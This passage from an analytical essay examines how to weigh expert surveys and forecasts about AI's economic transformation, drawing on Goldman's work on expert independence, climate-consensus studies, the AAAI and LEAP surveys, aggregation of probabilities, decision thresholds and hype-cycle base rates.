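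The correlation is harder to estimate. An assessor could check whether experts with the same employer or training agree more often than other experts do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often disagree sharply about when advanced AI will arrive. That suggests a correlation well below 1. (Language models did most of the drafting of their review, which RAND published, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

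The same discount applies to evidence for rapid change. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they describe as independent. These sources are probably less independent than that, because people who trade in prediction markets read the surveys and the models, and a striking new AI system can move all three in the same month.

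### When another opinion adds evidence

Philosophers have argued about when the number of people who hold a view is evidence for it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know what the guru thinks, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence. Goldman compared this to a rumor, which is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

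He then proved a more general result. Let *H* be some hypothesis, and suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe it. The likelihood ratio for their two opinions is a product:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

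Suppose an economist publishes an essay arguing that AI transformation is not near. She had a 60% chance of reaching that conclusion if it is correct and a 30% chance if it is mistaken, so her opinion favors it by 2 to 1. A columnist who agrees with 80% of what she writes, whether it is right or wrong, endorses the essay. His endorsement adds no evidence, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1, as it would if he agreed with only 40% of what she writes. A statistician then checks her data and also agrees. If the statistician had an 80% chance of agreeing if the economist is right and a 40% chance if she is wrong, their two opinions together favor the conclusion by 4 to 1.

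According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion can add evidence in two ways. The expert can reach it by a separate route, such as another experiment, or can hear the first expert's reasons and look seriously for flaws in them. Agreement between experts is not in itself a problem, since competent people will often agree because they are right. The formula for effective sample size should therefore use the correlation between their opinions that would remain if we already knew the truth.

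Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a layperson to side with the creationists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we may treat experts as independent unless we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field are often influenced by the same third person. His view seems right for AI, so an assessor should start by assuming that experts' opinions are positively correlated.

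Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that non-independent opinions can still count. He objects that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. If a thousand people compared several gurus and picked the one with the best record, their choice is evidence about him, even if they have believed everything he has said since. Jennifer Lackey makes a related objection in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). Someone who relies on another person's testimony can still watch for signs that it is wrong and take responsibility for trusting it, and then their agreement carries weight. She argues that someone who does neither hardly counts as an expert.

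These objections are good, but they don't justify relying on a simple head count of AI experts. A follower's choice of guru is informative only if the follower could tell good gurus from bad ones, and few people can yet check anyone's record of ten-year economic forecasts. An assessor can apply Lackey's point by asking whether each expert can name a claim in the original argument that they checked or rejected.

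Collecting opinions separately also helps. Lahno's *Challenging the Majority Rule* starts with a patient who asks several specialists for independent diagnoses and gets inconsistent answers. The patient can keep each doctor from hearing what the others found, but readers of public arguments about AI can't do the same with experts, because most of them knew what their colleagues thought before writing.

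### The precedent of climate science

Climate scientists have long disputed how to measure expert agreement. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers published between 1993 and 2003. About 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted that human activity was causing most of the recent warming, about 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

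John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013). Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts and found that 66.4% took no position on whether humans were causing warming, 32.6% endorsed the idea, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. At the team's request, 1,200 authors also rated their own papers. They were much less likely than the volunteers to say that a paper took no position, but the share of endorsements among papers that took one was again 97%.

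Critics disputed both the denominator and the claim. David Legates and colleagues, in *Climate Consensus and "Misinformation"* (2013), counted only 41 abstracts that explicitly said humans had caused most of the warming, which was 0.3% of the whole sample and 1% of the abstracts that took a position. The economist Richard Tol (2014) argued that the sample was unrepresentative and the ratings inconsistent, although he had little doubt that the consensus was real and correct.

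Legates and colleagues were right that many abstracts endorsed human-caused warming without saying that humans caused most of it. But their 0.3% is more misleading than the 97%, because scientists don't usually restate in an abstract what their readers already accept. Counting abstracts the same way could suggest that hardly any biologists accept evolution. The 97% still applies only to the claim that Cook's team rated, so it cannot settle how fast the planet will warm or what governments should do about it.

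The share of skeptics also depends on which experts are surveyed. When Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists in 2009, 82% of 3,146 respondents agreed that human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures. Of the 77 climatologists who published mainly on climate change, 75 agreed.

Opponents of climate policy nonetheless made the question look open for years, largely by pointing out that some scientists disagreed. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed a petition denying that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. By the organizers' own count, only 39 of them were climatologists. Millions of Americans had degrees that qualified them to sign, so the petition is compatible with almost any level of agreement among scientists. Newspapers contributed by quoting one scientist from each side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance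 as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles from four leading US newspapers and found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations of warming.

A reporter who quotes one AI enthusiast and one AI skeptic may be hiding the balance of opinion in the same way. But AI skeptics differ from the climate dissenters in two ways. Climate scientists were judging the cause of something they had already measured, while AI experts are predicting something that hasn't happened. And no survey has found 97% of AI experts on one side of a question about near-term transformation, so calling skeptics "deniers" wrongly implies that enthusiasts have a consensus behind them.

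### The AAAI survey

Skeptics can also cite a survey. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The panel surveyed the association's community, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

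Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, reported the result for the technology site eWeek under a headline claiming that 76% of AI researchers considered AGI an "unrealistic goal". The respondents had doubted one way of reaching AGI, not the goal itself, as the article's text acknowledged. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, was closer but still inaccurate, because the question covered all current approaches, not only language models.

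The question also set no date for AGI. A researcher who expected a new method to deliver AGI by 2030 would have answered "unlikely", and so would one who thought AGI was centuries away. "Current" is ambiguous too. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so anyone checking today whether the 76% were right has to decide which later systems are scaled-up versions of what existed then and which are new approaches. Researchers could easily disagree about that.

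Another result in the AAAI (2025) survey suggests that many respondents were thinking about methods rather than dates. Of those who answered a question about how much of the technique needed for human-level reasoning must be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data, 61.8% said at least half. Someone with that opinion should doubt that scaling up today's mostly learned systems will produce AGI, even if they expect researchers to combine symbolic and learned methods soon.

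Suppose an assessor counts the 76% of respondents who doubted scaling alone as skeptics about near-term AGI, and expects that share to be 20% if AGI is near and 60% if it isn't. With 475 respondents and a correlation of 0.2 between their answers, the survey then favors "not near" by about 28 to 1. But if AGI needs a new method, most researchers might doubt scaling even when AGI is close. With expected shares of 60% and 80%, the same survey favors "not near" by only 1.3 to 1. The second pair seems more reasonable because the question gave no date, so the survey is good evidence that researchers doubted scaling alone but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. It doesn't support skepticism about economic impact, because its scaling question didn't cover the economy.

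The sample also calls for caution. About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, although AAAI notes that academia is not developing the leading models. The report's introduction doesn't include a response rate. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on robots and other AI with a physical body, a topic where AAAI warns of self-selection. If half of the 475 answered on AGI, the 76% comes from fewer than 240 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

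### Who is counted and who answers

An assessor has to decide who counts as an expert before looking at the answers, and should base that decision on the claim being assessed. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask whether a method will keep improving, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals change their procedures or what limits economic growth. A survey about transformation therefore also needs economists and historians of technology. Sarma and colleagues likewise want forecasters to draw on more disciplines.

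People also choose their fields partly because of what they believe. Someone who thinks AI will change everything is more likely to go into AI research than someone who thinks it is a fad, so a survey of AI researchers will tend to include too many enthusiasts. A survey limited to people who have written books about AI hype would include too many skeptics.

Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 shows how the mix of respondents can change a result. They asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

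| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

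People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, and the median date across all groups was the same as theirs. If every group had replied at the same rate, the overall median would probably have been later. These forecasts are too old to be evidence about AI's prospects now, but uneven response rates can still skew a survey's results.

Skeptics may be especially reluctant to answer survey questions about AGI, because many regard the questions as confused and some will not want to spend time on them. Müller and Bostrom tried to reduce this effect by coining a neutral term, "high-level machine intelligence", because familiar terms could put off certain groups and bias the results. Enthusiasts who are busy building AI systems may not reply either.

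A twofold difference in response rates can determine which hypothesis a survey appears to support. In the earlier survey, 40% of respondents were skeptical. If skeptics were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among all the experts invited is about 57%, close to the 60% expected if transformation isn't near. If skeptics were twice as likely to reply, the true share is 25%, close to the 20% expected if it is near. A larger sample doesn't help, because the same bias affects the extra replies. The organizers can do more by pressing a random sample of the people who didn't answer to reply, and comparing their opinions with those of the original respondents.

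Even when a survey asks the right people, the share of skeptics depends on how the assessor defines a skeptic. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 of the 170 respondents thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 90%, but only two thought it would never reach 10%. A writer could use the same answers to report that either 16.5% or 1.2% of experts were skeptics.

### Interests on both sides

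Experts may also have something to gain from their opinions. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. The researchers needn't have lied, because interests can affect which questions people ask and which results they find convincing.

Staff at AI companies often own shares whose value depends on investors expecting rapid progress. Professional critics and academics can have interests too. A critic with a newsletter, speaking fees and a reputation for calling AI overhyped could lose income and standing by changing their mind. A researcher who has spent a career on symbolic reasoning may honestly believe that learned systems need more of it, but would also benefit if funders agreed.

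An interest doesn't make an opinion false, but people's statements are more informative when they go against their interests, and an assessor can allow for this in the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that the head of an AI company would publicly call transformation near 95% of the time if it were near and 85% of the time if it were not. Her saying it is near then favors "near" by only about 1.1 to 1 (95/85), while her saying it is not near favors "not near" by 3 to 1 (15/5). With the same numbers reversed for a professional critic, calling AI overhyped favors "not near" by about 1.1 to 1, and admitting that transformation is close favors "near" by 3 to 1.

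Goldman was more worried about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders have trouble detecting it and additional experts from the field will have it too. A shared bias raises the correlation in the formula for effective sample size. Fifty employees of one AI company, all with stock options, may provide little more evidence than one of them. The same is true of fifty academics who compete with that company for attention and funding. An assessor who can do only ten interviews should therefore spread them across employers, disciplines and sources of income, even if that means leaving out some of the best-known experts.

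## Measuring how strongly experts doubt

Suppose three panels of ten economists each give the probability that AI will transform the economy by the end of 2036. On the first panel, all ten say 18%. On the second, nine say 10% and one says 90%. On the third, all ten say 1%. If we count anyone below 50% as a skeptic, the panels are 100%, 90% and 100% skeptical. This count doesn't distinguish the first panel from the third, although their probabilities differ by a factor of eighteen. It also ranks the second panel as the least skeptical, although nine of its ten members doubt more strongly than anyone on the first.

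An assessor should therefore ask for probabilities and look at all of them. With ten people, the assessor can read every answer. With several hundred, the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles are usually enough, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents many of the LEAP forecasts this way. People usually also want a single figure for the whole group, and there are three common ways to get one.

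| Panel | Share below 50% | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 18% | 100% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Nine at 10%, one at 90% | 90% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Ten at 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

### Mean, median and pooled odds

The mean is the right figure for someone who trusts every member of the panel equally, but one person can move it a long way. If nine economists say 0.1% and one says 90%, the mean is about 9%, which is about ninety times what the nine believe.

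One unusual answer barely changes the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. Murphy and colleagues note that the median combines forecasts quite well in many settings. But it can hide the views of a large minority. If six economists say 1% and four say 90%, the median is 1%.

Medians can also fail to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts each divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is then 10%, so the medians total only 30%. LEAP's organizers therefore report means when a question asks people to divide 100% among several outcomes.

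To pool the odds, an assessor converts each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds, takes the *n*th root for *n* people, and converts the result back to a probability. On the split panel, nine people have odds of 1/9 and one has odds of 9. The product is 9⁻⁸, its tenth root is about 0.17, and the pooled probability is about 15%.

Pooled odds are very sensitive to answers near 0% or 100%. If the economist at 90% had said one in a million instead, the median would still be 10% and the mean would be 9%, but the pooled probability would be 3.4%. If she had said 0%, the pooled probability would be zero, whatever the other nine thought. Similarly, a single answer of 100% would raise it to 100%.

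The mean, the median and the pooled odds can't be more extreme than the most extreme expert's answer, but sometimes the best combined estimate is. Suppose two experts start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that favors "no" by 4 to 1. Each will say 20%, and so will all three averages. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1 against and would say about 6%. Murphy and colleagues cite a related result by Ranjan and Gneiting, who showed that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. AI experts share so much of their evidence that the combined estimate should probably be only slightly more extreme than the averages, but nobody knows by how much.

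### Uncertainty and disagreement

The 18% panel and the split panel have the same mean for different reasons. Everyone on the 18% panel is unsure. On the split panel, people are fairly sure of opposite things. For a yes-or-no event, an assessor can separate the two with a formula called the law of total variance. If *m* is the panel's mean probability and *p* is each member's:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

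The left side is the total variation, which is 0.148 for both panels. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty within people, and the variance of *p* is the disagreement between them. On the 18% panel, all of the variation is uncertainty. On the split panel, 0.090 is uncertainty and 0.058, or 39% of the total, is disagreement.

LEAP applies the same law to questions about quantities. For example, it asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Each forecaster gave a median, a 25th percentile (a figure they thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile (a figure they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding). Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three figures and combined the curves.

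The middle expert's median forecast was 18% of work hours. A quarter of experts had medians of 9% or less, and a quarter had medians of 30% or more. Individual experts' ranges were about as wide, with a typical 25th percentile of 9% and a typical 75th percentile of 28%. Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 53% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for 47%. For 2025 the split had been 65% and 35%, so disagreement made up a larger share of the variation in the longer-range forecasts. Across all the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

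LEAP didn't ask for any percentile below the 25th or above the 75th, so the ends of each curve are extrapolations. This weakens the result as evidence about transformation, because an outcome that large is likely to fall at one end.

The split is still useful, because uncertainty and disagreement call for different responses. The assessor needs better evidence about AI if experts are all unsure, but if they disagree, someone is probably making a mistake, and it's worth finding out who has the better record. LEAP's organizers found that an expert's profession was little help with this, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, and most disagreement was within each group. One expert wrote that there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

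An individual skeptic's percentiles are also more informative than her median. Suppose two skeptics both expect AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030, but one gives a range of 9% to 11% and the other gives 4% to 25%. If the answer turns out to be 25%, the first was badly overconfident, while the result is still within the second's range.

### LEAP's forecasts of AGI

About once a month, LEAP sends its panel five or six questions and asks members to explain their answers in writing. Experts receive $2,000 a year for taking part in full, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy on questions it can score. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

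The experts are a broader group than most surveys of AI researchers have reached, but only 280 of the roughly 4,000 on the institute's lists (7%) completed a survey. Invited experts could also recommend others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement long interested in advanced AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. The institute gives people from underrepresented groups more weight, and it reports that this hardly changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how impatient people are with questions about AGI.

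Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Its AGI question, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but couldn't match good air traffic controllers would not count.

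The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Because the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, an assessor has to multiply each of those percentages by 80% to get the overall chance by that date.

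| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts gave AGI about a one in five chance of arriving by 2039. Their overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, if we draw a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would therefore be misleading, because it implies that they had ruled out AGI in the 2030s and were more confident about 2050 than they were.

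If the 20% were spread evenly from 2027 through 2039, the chance by the end of 2036 would be about 15%. Anyone who gives a 15% chance counts as a skeptic in a headcount but is far from dismissing the possibility.

These overall figures are approximate, partly because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 20%, and the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes this century, at 10%, 25% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 25%, multiply to 20%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 10%, 20% and 10%, with a median of 10%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

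Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier middle date of 2047. Other groups can give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a forecasting survey of 421 people, most of whom joined after seeing it on X or in a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Unlike LEAP's definition of AGI, though, that term seems to include physical tasks. Epoch's figures are also headcounts, so they don't show whether the people who expected it by 2030 were 51% or 95% sure.

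### LEAP's forecasts of AI's impact

In the same wave, LEAP asked how much AI will have affected society by the end of 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale that the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. The scale has ten levels and is roughly logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each step up means a much larger effect. The question covered levels 5 to 10. A leading brand of windshield wipers is at level 5, and the VCR is at level 6.

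| Level | Silver's examples | Experts' average | Superforecasters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards, social media (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10, epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

As the institute reported, experts considered level 8, an effect on a par with electricity's, the most likely. They gave it a 35% chance, and gave larger effects (levels 9 and 10 together) the same chance. Their average chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's was 70%, a little higher than nine months earlier. Anyone who cites LEAP's date of 2050 to show that experts are skeptical about transformation should cite this figure too.

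At first sight the two sets of answers conflict. If experts see about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, it seems odd that they see a 35% chance that AI will have matched or exceeded the Industrial Revolution by 2040. An assessor can work out what they would have to believe for both to be true:

P(level 9 or 10) = P(AGI) × P(level 9 or 10, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(level 9 or 10, given no AGI)

Suppose AGI would bring an effect of that size by 2040 with 90% probability. With a 20% chance of AGI, that accounts for 18 of the 35 percentage points (0.2 × 90%). The other 17 have to come from the 80% of cases without AGI, so the chance of such an effect in those cases must be about 21%. That isn't absurd, because the definition of AGI is so strict that AI could transform medicine, software and research without meeting it, by failing in a few occupations or costing six times as much as a person.

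Some of the gap may also come from how the institute combined the answers. It used medians for the AGI figures and means for the impact figures, and a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median. On the split panel of economists, using the mean instead of the median was enough to raise the figure from 10% to 18%.

The impact forecasts deserve less weight than the AGI forecasts in one respect, because they can't be scored. The institute considers the impact scale inherently subjective and will never declare which level AI reached, so a panelist will lose no points for giving level 10 a 50% chance or a 0% chance. The AGI question at least has a criterion, although the panel itself judges whether it has been met.

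### How much doubt it takes to change a decision

The difference between a 2% and a 20% chance of transformation can matter a great deal to someone who has to prepare for it, even though transformation is unlikely in both cases.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on a system for retraining and supporting workers, in case AI displaces a large share of them by 2036. If that happens and the system doesn't exist, improvising one will cost an extra $10 billion. If it doesn't happen, the $1 billion is wasted. The government should build the system if

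probability × $10 billion > $1 billion

which means if the probability is above 10%. At 2%, the expected saving is $200 million and the government should keep its money. At 20%, the expected saving is $2 billion and it should build. Two advisers could give these probabilities, both truthfully tell the minister that mass displacement is "unlikely", and be recommending opposite policies.

The threshold depends on the decision. If a written plan cost $50 million and could save the government $5 billion, the threshold would be 1% and both advisers should support the plan. If the full system cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 40% and both should oppose it. So a skeptic needs to say which side of the threshold she is on, but she doesn't always need to give a precise probability. The same is true of an enthusiast, whose advice on all three decisions would be the same at 60% as at 95%.

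The choice between mean and median can also affect the government's decision. If it consulted the split panel, it would favor building based on the mean of 18% but be exactly undecided based on the median of 10%. A government that trusts all ten economists equally should use the mean, because the expected saving is proportional to the probability. If it has a good reason to distrust the economist who said 90%, it can give her less weight, but it should decide that before seeing how it affects the result.

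The government needs the probability of displacement, which LEAP's figure of roughly 15% for AGI by 2036 doesn't provide on its own. If only AGI could cause displacement, and AGI had a 50% chance of doing so in time, the probability would be 7.5% and the government shouldn't build. If AGI had an 80% chance, the probability would be 12% and the government should build. The decision here depends on how far the government agrees with the impact skeptics.

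### The dispute over the Wave 5 summary

Participants in LEAP's fifth wave predicted when AI systems would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post on February 23, 2026, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

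Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the word "bullish" but didn't challenge the dates. It complained that the blog post had left out a passage from the full report, in which many forecasters doubted that beating the superforecasters' score would mean much. Like Good Judgment, these forecasters objected to questions where access to data matters more than judgment, such as those about the weather. That score also came from a single exercise in 2024, on different questions from those that AI systems now answer.

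Some expected an AI system to win partly by luck, because the institute tests several every two weeks. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the score by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

Good Judgment was right that readers of the blog post could easily misjudge what superforecasters believed. The post was incomplete rather than false, since it did say that the significance of the achievement "is debated". "Bullish" was a fair description of when superforecasters expected AI to reach the score, but a poor guide to what many of them thought the score would show.

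The full range of answers would have helped, since the median could be 2028 even if many people expected a much later date. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. But even the full range would not have distinguished someone who expected AI to become the better forecaster from someone who expected it to get lucky on weather questions. Both could have answered 2028, though the second might firmly doubt AI's capabilities. To tell them apart, the institute would have needed another question, such as when an AI system will beat a team of superforecasters on new geopolitical questions that both answer at the same time.

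The argument continued after AI systems improved. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the result stated in the title of its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment replied that the institute was still comparing new systems with people's performance in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment this requires becomes less reliable every month.

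Other forecasters take the progress seriously but see limits to the evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, says AI is now close to skilled humans. It reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, but compares such results to exhibition matches. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, goes further and claims that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests about a year earlier. A government deciding whether to build a retraining system would need answers to such questions.

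## Using the record of overhyped technologies as a base rate

Many skeptics start by arguing that promoters have called hundreds of technologies revolutionary, and that hardly any changed the economy as much as electricity did. Someone who knows only that a technology has excited promoters should therefore think it very unlikely to have that much effect. Enthusiasts will give specific reasons why AI is different, but the promoters of nanotechnology and nuclear fusion had specific reasons too. Anyone who exempts each new technology because its promoters argue well will be wrong nearly every time.

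That is a good reason to start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a group of comparable past cases (a reference class). But that reason doesn't establish what the rate is, or how far later evidence should move an estimate away from that rate.

### Counts of technologies that rose and fell

The best-known data come from Gartner, a research firm that has published a "hype cycle" chart of emerging technologies since 1995. Gartner places each technology on a curve. Expectations climb to a peak as a new invention attracts attention, then fall into the "trough of disillusionment". Then people slowly find practical uses for the technology, and it comes into ordinary use.

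The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of Gartner's hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) because he couldn't find anyone who had done it. He pointed out that, of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming became commonplace, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition, which had seemed almost ready, took decades longer. According to a summary by TechRecipe, more than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, but only a few, such as cloud computing, 3D printing, natural language search and electronic ink, had developed roughly as the curve predicts. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

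In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist (2024) extended his work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. It concluded that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle.

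The overall rate of adoption is above that fifth, which counts only technologies that fell into the trough and then became widely used. The Economist notes that lots of others, including solar power and social media, become widely used without falling in, but the article doesn't give an overall rate. If every technology that climbed out of the trough became widely used, then the fifth that completed the cycle are the four in ten that recovered. That means about half of all technologies fell into the trough, with 20% recovering and 30% not. A technology already in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovery, which is better than "easy come, easy go" suggests.

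*What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Funk, 2019) relied on economic data instead of Gartner's charts. The US government had spent more than $30 billion on fusion research, and no fusion plant had generated electricity. In 2001 the National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, but Funk put the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes at far less than $5 billion. Ride-sharing companies lost over $7 billion in 2018 alone. Funk also argued that decades of slowing productivity growth should lower expectations of new technology.

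Sales and losses are better evidence than moods because they are easier to check. But Funk compared a forecast for all of nanotechnology with the market for two materials, which exaggerates the shortfall. He also picked his cases to show that hype is common, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. Some of them look like worse choices now. He thought solar cell enthusiasts were ignoring the economics, but five years later The Economist described solar power as rising steadily with no bust.

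### What the counts do not measure

The Gartner counts measure adoption, so electronic ink can qualify as a success without visibly affecting economic growth. If two of the 200 technologies had matched electricity's economic effect, which seems generous, the base rate for transformation would be 1%. On this point, the skeptics have a stronger case than the figures they usually quote would give them.

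Gartner also chose which technologies to list. In 2010 it assessed 1,800 technologies in 75 hype cycle reports, according to a press release carried by Hypergrid Business, *Gartner's 2010 Hype Cycle Special Report Evaluates Maturity of 1,800 Technologies* (2010). Mullany's count covers only the chart for emerging technologies, and another chart might have given a different rate. His review also found that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream, as the networking blog ipSpace.net noted in *Worth Reading* (2020). A count that includes only technologies people noticed will miss these successes.

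Name changes can also distort the base rate. Funk complained that technology magazines forecast essentially the same technologies each year under different names. If the names on a chart change in the same way, one disappointing technology can count as several failures, and a technology that succeeds under a new name can count as a failure under its old one.

Someone also has to decide which technologies have been in the trough, and Mullany and The Economist disagree about cloud computing, although both used Gartner's charts. Mullany considered it one of the few technologies to follow the curve, while The Economist says it rose in "a pretty straight line", without euphoria or a bust. The business professor Ethan Mollick told the magazine that such "vibe-based data" make it hard to say much definitively.

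Researchers have tried to check Gartner's placements against measurable data. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, studied 46 technologies on the charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar cells and power plants that turn coal into gas, they compared Gartner's method with counts of news articles and internet searches. They "strongly criticize" the approach and want Gartner to base it on an explicit mathematical model. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and concluded that hype patterns vary a lot. Each comparison covered only three technologies. Still, if there is no standard curve, knowing that AI is "in the trough" is little help in predicting what will happen next.

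In 2024, people tried to place AI on the curve. That August, Sharon Goldman (2024) wrote in Fortune, in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, that this fall would be painful but not a bad thing. The Economist reported that shares in the Western firms behind the AI boom had fallen 10% from their peak, and that only 5.1% of US companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. Skeptics could read this as the start of a collapse, and enthusiasts as the dip before a recovery. US firms' use of AI has grown considerably since then, so anyone who had already counted AI among the technologies that had collapsed would have to reclassify it.

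A crash in share prices wouldn't settle the matter either. British investors lost heavily on railway shares in the 19th century, but the companies used the money to build a network that transformed the economy. When the dotcom bubble burst in 2000, 135 big internet companies failed, but the fiber-optic cables telecoms firms had paid for became the infrastructure of today's internet. A similar crash in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much, which can happen with or without a transformation.

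### Electricity and the AI winters as reference classes

Enthusiasts prefer to compare AI with steam power and electricity. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, because they spread through most industries and make many other inventions possible. On the scale used in the LEAP survey, electricity is a "technology of the century". If one such technology arrives every hundred years on average, the chance of one in any given decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. That figure covers all technologies, so AI's own chance must be lower, though perhaps not by much if AI is the leading candidate.

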